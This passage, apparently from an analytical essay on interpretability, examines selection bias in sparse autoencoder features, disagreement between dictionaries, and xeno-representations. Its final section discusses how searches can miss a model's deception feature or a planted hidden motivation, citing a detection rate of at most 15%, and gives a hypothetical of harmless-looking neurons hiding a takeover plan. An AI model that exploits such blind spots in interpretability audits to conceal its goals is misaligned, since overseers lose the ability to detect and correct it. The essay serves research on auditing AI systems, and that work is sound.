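Alternatively, the verbalizer may just repeat the model's input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with an NLA for Qwen3-8B that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The NLA explained about 80% of the variance, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached 64%, so most of the variance explained could come from the recent text alone. The standard version quoted an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens, so copying is probably a smaller problem there.

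Bazzani and Mossing also provide evidence that the descriptions contain more than the model can readily report. Under almost every wording they tried, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, from the descriptions than from the text itself. With longer training, however, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems, even as the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details that help more with reconstruction replace those that help little.

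NLAs avoid choosing which features to describe, but their descriptions can still be selective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in an activation may not be expressible in language. Such information would tend to fall in the 20–40% of the variance that the text fails to reproduce. To measure how much this missing variance affects the model's behaviour, researchers could replace a layer's activations with the reconstructed ones on every token and calculate the loss recovered. A reconstructor that sees only the recent text would show how much of the recovered loss comes from copying.

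## What chosen features can show about the model's real structure

The features that researchers display, such as those for Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, can seem to show that a model computes with concepts much like those people use. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes this belief as common in machine learning and finds the evidence for it mixed. When the evidence consists of SAE features, the inference needs three premises:

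1. The dictionary's features are true features.
2. The interpretable features are typical of the rest.
3. The model uses each feature for what its name describes.

If the first premise is false, the features may reflect the SAE more than the model. If the second is false, the conclusion holds for only part of the model. If the third is false, the names describe the text and not the computation. Selection bias is an error about the second premise, but choosing features for their clear meanings can also make the other two look better supported than they are.

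### Dictionaries that disagree

If a model has a single list of true features and SAEs find it, different dictionaries for the same layer should largely agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made up of features that don't split into simpler ones.

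"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" studied eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, to test whether SAEs leave information out. Single features from a larger SAE were added to a smaller one. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. This result is robust to selection bias because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the features.

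Researchers can test whether features split into simpler ones by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in an existing dictionary instead of on activations. One meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The sparsity penalty favours merged features, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as perpendicular directions of length 1. A small dictionary can learn these six directions, so that a blue square activates two features at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own direction, so that a blue square activates one feature at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, with equally good reconstruction. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss even if the model always handles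 colour and shape separately.

The Einstein example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse and will split directions into a few parts whether or not the model builds them that way. But Leask and colleagues also found that the parts resemble features that smaller SAEs learned directly from activations. A dictionary's size therefore seems to affect which units it contains. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

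Dictionaries of the same size also differ in their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder directions as when they compared decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

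Each SAE training run may find a different part of one long list of true features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one, a share that fell slowly as they added runs. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would appear in just one (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore turn up far more reliably than others.

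The overlap between dictionaries trained with different random seeds depends on the set-up. Longer training increased it, and SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Larger dictionaries leave out less information but overlapped less across seeds, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the true features by training ever larger SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, for one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser criterion that used only the decoder directions, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable features covered a similar region of activation space from run to run, so they were not just noise.

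This could happen if the model stores something that has no natural divisions. For example, Leask and colleagues cite research in which the activations for the days of the week formed a circle. Two SAEs could divide such a circle at different points, and each would have features that the other lacks. Both would describe something real, but the boundaries between their features would be arbitrary.

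A feature that recurs in every run isn't necessarily a true feature either. Every run is trained to use few active features, so they could all learn the same "blue square" compound. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers also can't infer from an SAE's good performance that its features are reproducible. The first premise is therefore too strong for a dictionary as a whole, though it may be true of some features.

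### Whether the recurring features are the interpretable ones

Features that recur across runs tend to be easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs had higher detection scores on average. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that stable and unstable features also had different kinds of descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. GPT-5 could classify a feature as stable or unstable from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

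Removing the stable features also did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They removed more of these to compensate for how rarely they were active, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable features.

Anyone who checks only interpretable features for reproducibility will tend to overestimate how reproducible the dictionary is. An interpretable feature can still be unique to one SAE training run, so a clear meaning is not enough to show that the feature belongs to the model. For example, one feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description has a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the second SAE is only 0.10.

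Comparing two separately trained models is a harder test than comparing two SAEs for one model. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models on the same data from different random seeds, then trained a dictionary on each. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activity correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. All four features in their detailed case studies had close matches, with correlations of 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64.

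All four features come from the set that the researchers picked because they were easy to analyse. Across the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance that a feature and its match have in common, is 83% for the Arabic feature but only 52% at the median. The chosen features therefore make the two models look more alike than the typical feature does.

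The median is still well above the 0.46 for neurons. Part of that gap may arise because each feature had thousands of candidates for its closest match, while each neuron had only 512. The researchers don't report whether interpretable features had closer matches than the rest. The results for different seeds suggest they would, but four features that all have clear meanings aren't enough to tell.

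A close match could also come from the text both models read, since even two random networks could each have a feature for "Stark". Repeating the matching between two random networks would show how much of the 0.72 comes from the text.

Similar effects on the output would be better evidence, since SAE training doesn't use the output. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each feature's activity by its effect on the token that actually followed, features with similar activity also proved useful for predicting the same tokens. The correlation between two features' effects on all the possible next tokens can still be low. It is only 0.23 for the two Arabic features. In the most extreme case, two features for the journal abbreviation "pone" (PLOS ONE) have a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative one in their effects. Bricken and colleagues explain that each feature has one or a few large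 effects, which agree, and thousands of tiny ones, which are mostly interference. Both "pone" features, for example, strongly promote the full stop that comes next in citations.

They also found features that resemble units described in earlier research, including a base64 neuron in models with a different design. Such comparisons have a strong selection effect, because earlier papers mostly describe units that someone could name. An uninterpretable feature could exist in every language model without anyone noticing the match. The researchers found no clear equivalent of the emotion neurons in an earlier study of a model trained on images and text.

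### What the remaining features might be

The second premise is doubtful because more interpretable features recur more often across runs. The rest of the model may use human-like concepts that researchers have not yet recognised, or it may use something else. Which of these is true affects how much researchers can learn about the rest by studying the interpretable part.

The most hopeful position is explanatory optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define in two versions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for an AI's behaviour, as long as the AI belongs to a certain class of explanatory complexity. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions assume people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The idea is based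 on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other in its class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave the class of complexity for later work to define. They do argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version, because the research cannot reach its goal if a model relies heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make understandable to people. This need is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

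Even the strong version wouldn't support the second premise, because it implies only that people could understand the remaining features, not that those features resemble the ones they already understand. One feature might take a sentence to explain and another a year of study, and researchers who generalised from the first would be wrong about the second.

Freiesleben takes a middle position, that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. One piece of evidence is that researchers can adapt a trained network to a new task with little data, so it must have learned something more general than quirks of its first dataset. Another comes from experiments in which researchers choose examples of a concept, such as a colour, find a matching direction in a network's activations, and test whether changing the activation along it affects the output. These experiments have shown that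 image networks use colours to recognise fire engines. However, this method cannot find non-human concepts, because people have to supply the examples.

The evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail. In one case, noise that people can't see makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites research suggesting that such failures arise partly because networks use patterns that people ignore but that reliably predict the right answer in ordinary images. For instance, a sweater's texture could identify it as reliably as its shape. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. Most of this evidence is about image classifiers, though, and language models may use concepts closer to people's because they learn from human writing.

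Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) state the least hopeful view most clearly in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They use M for the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Anything in M but outside H is a "xeno-representation". They argue that the field has found mostly familiar concepts because its methods favor them. Many methods start from a human label, and researchers usually judge even the others by whether people can label the results. On this view, s in the selection formula is close to zero outside H, so the published features are very weak evidence of how large the rest of M is.

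They support this with a counting argument. A property of a model's internal state is any way of dividing the possible states into two groups. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states, and therefore 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. People could never write down more than a tiny fraction of these.

The argument shows that xeno-representations could exist, but not that models have any. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no model uses. When a model does compute a property, the part of the network that computes it is a finite description of that property. Whether people can understand the description depends on its length and structure, which counting can't reveal. Pierucci and colleagues' point about sampling is much stronger and doesn't need the mathematics.

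They also propose a test for xeno-representations. A candidate should be repeatedly identifiable across contexts, and changing it should have reproducible effects on the model, but attempts to describe its meaning should keep failing or conflicting with each other. Researchers usually find a feature with a clear meaning first and then check whether it has an effect. Because the test reverses this order, it would also be a good way to sample features without favouring the interpretable ones.

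### Features that people understood later

A feature without a description could be beyond human understanding, or nobody may have worked it out yet. Two cases show how hard it is to tell which.

The first example comes from Bricken and colleagues. Their dictionary of 512 features has one feature that is active on base64 text, while their dictionary of 4,096 features has three. One of the three responds mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers then noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded its strongest examples and found stretches of ordinary text characters (ASCII). None of the strongest examples for the other two features contained such text.

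The third feature had a precise meaning, which anyone can check with a base64 decoder. It looked uninterpretable because people can't read base64 by eye. The comparison covers only the examples that activate the feature most strongly, so it doesn't show how well the description fits its weaker activations.

The second case is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. The introduction *what are polysemantic neurons* explains how researchers could test whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars share. If it responded to sleekness, for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the introduction, experiments of this kind found that such neurons were active only on cats and cars.

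Cammarata interprets the neuron as a V-shape detector, based on more than its response to cats and cars. It also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to the Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If this interpretation is right, the earlier tests ruled out some common themes, such as sleekness, and people wrongly concluded that no common theme existed.

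In an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes polysemanticity as "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Both cases support this, but they are also selected examples. Researchers rarely write up features they still can't explain after weeks of work, because features with a surprising meaning make better stories.

Researchers could estimate how common such successes are by drawing 100 features at random from those without a good description and spending a fixed amount of effort on each. If they found descriptions for 30, and these predicted the features' activity on new text, then people merely hadn't understood yet at least about 30% of the undescribed features, give or take 9 percentage points for sampling error. The other 70 would remain undecided, because failing to find a description doesn't show that none exists. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that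 a candidate xeno-representation may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

Single features therefore can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. Pessimists can always point to the features that remain undescribed, and optimists can reply that describing them takes more time. Both sides could instead predict how quickly the undescribed share will shrink as effort increases, and measuring it would test their predictions.

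### Labels that fit too much

Any set of inputs has a common theme if the label is vague enough. "Things with edges" fits cats, cars and nearly everything else. To explain a neuron, a label has to exclude most of the inputs on which the neuron is inactive.

Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of image patches, all of which contain something pointed. If 40% of all patches contain something pointed, the neuron is active on only one in 20 of the patches that fit the label "pointed shapes". Now suppose a narrower label, such as "a V that opens upwards", also fits all the active patches but fits only 3% of patches overall. The neuron is active on two in three of the patches that fit this label. Both labels fit every example a reader would see, but only the narrower one is much use for predicting when the neuron is active.

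By this standard, the most valuable evidence for the V-shape interpretation comes from inputs that don't activate the neuron, such as the snail's shell. That evidence would be stronger if someone had written down the label before testing it on a random set of pointed and rounded objects.

Some research on image networks has used a very low threshold for deciding that a unit detects a concept. Freiesleben criticises a well-known method that compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that people have marked as showing a concept. The researchers divided the area where the two parts overlap by the total area they cover, and counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the result was above 4%. Their best published example reached only 30%.

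A loose label can also make a non-human concept look human. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a program's result. The label "a violated expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might represent something more precise that people have no word for. Researchers who accepted the rough label would count the feature as interpretable and underestimate how many unfamiliar distinctions the model makes.

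Very specific labels have the opposite weakness. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. Such a label is usefully easy to prove wrong, but its length also gives its author more freedom to fit the examples at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, so a good explanation is shorter than the data and still lets people predict new cases. A researcher could test whether the label that mentions righteousness predicts this neuron's activity on new text better than "pleasure at a good bargain" does. If it doesn't, the extra detail doesn't help explain the neuron.

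### What the model uses a feature for

The third premise goes beyond predicting when a feature is active. Freiesleben counts part of a network as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use similar conditions and add a third, that researchers can make the model misclassify an input as an instance of the concept by changing the model's activations.

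The Arabic-script feature does well on all three tests. Its activity correlates at 0.74 with a simple measure of whether the text is in Arabic script, and ablating it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and set the feature to its highest observed value, the model produced text in Arabic script.

Features that nobody has tested this way may not do as well. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules) in which some SAE features correlated with interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The supposed reasoning features that responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" suggest a similar problem in ordinary language.

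Naming a unit after a concept can also make it seem that the unit handles that concept alone. In one image network, researchers linked 37 units to aeroplanes, so calling any one of them "the aeroplane unit" would be misleading. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would reduce the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes only slightly. This is a guess based on the small effects of removing single units, and removing all 37 together could reduce that ability much more if the units can compensate for one another.

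Even if all three premises were true, it would still be unclear what makes a concept human-like. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "base64 that encodes ASCII" is a human concept, although most people have never heard of it. The pleasure of a righteous bargain is also a human concept, at least since Cammarata described it. Every successful interpretation then adds to the set of human concepts, so the claim that models use human concepts becomes almost the same as the claim that people can learn the concepts models use.

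That claim is different from the claim that models use concepts people already had. Displayed features can make this latter claim look better supported than it is, because a researcher scrolling through a dictionary of features is most likely to stop at a familiar one.

### Which claims survive selection

Some conclusions need only one good feature, while others depend on all the features that nobody displayed. The table sorts the common ones.

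| Kind of claim | Example | Survives selection? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has a direction for Arabic script that affects its output | Yes | A causal test on fresh data |
| Proportion | Most of the model's features are interpretable | No | Ratings of a random sample, including rare features |
| Completeness | The interpretable features explain this layer | No | Coverage, including the effect of the reconstruction error |
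| Similarity | Two models learn the same features | No | Matches for a random sample, compared with random networks |
| Absence | The model has no feature for deception | No | The chance that the search would have missed one |

A researcher can still show that a particular feature exists despite selection bias, because how the feature was found doesn't change what happens when someone ablates it. The feature also doesn't have to be canonical. Even if another SAE would split an Arabic-script feature in two, it is still true that the original direction responds to Arabic script and that the model uses it. The researcher does have to correct for having searched many features and run the causal test on new data, because otherwise the feature may match the concept only by chance. A single feature can't show that its direction is one of the model's basic units.

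Calculating proportion, completeness or similarity requires the missing features as well. In the comparison of two models, for instance, the four case studies alone would suggest a typical match of about 0.9 rather than 0.72.

Claims that a model lacks a feature are the least reliable, and they matter most for safety. Suppose a model has a feature for deception, an SAE has a 50% chance of learning it, and researchers have a 60% chance of recognising it if the SAE does. They would find it only 30% of the time. Someone who initially gave even odds that the model has such a feature should still put the chance at 41% after a search finds nothing. Training several SAEs with different seeds would help, but less than it seems, since some features almost never reappear across seeds.

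A behaviour such as deception may also not correspond to a single feature. In the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful first frame, but expects the building blocks of deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking. The Hindustan Times illustrates a related worry of Neel Nanda's with a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks, when active together, might be part of a plan to take over the world. Both neurons would have accurate, harmless labels, so searching the labels would not reveal the plan.

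Researchers can measure how often a search misses a behaviour by planting the behaviour in a model and then searching for it. In Anthropic's test with a hidden motivation, investigators using natural language autoencoders found the motivation at most 15% of the time. At that rate, a search that found nothing would lower the estimated probability that a model has such a motivation from 50% to only 46%. SAE searches need similar tests with a range of planted behaviours, including some that the investigators have no existing word for.
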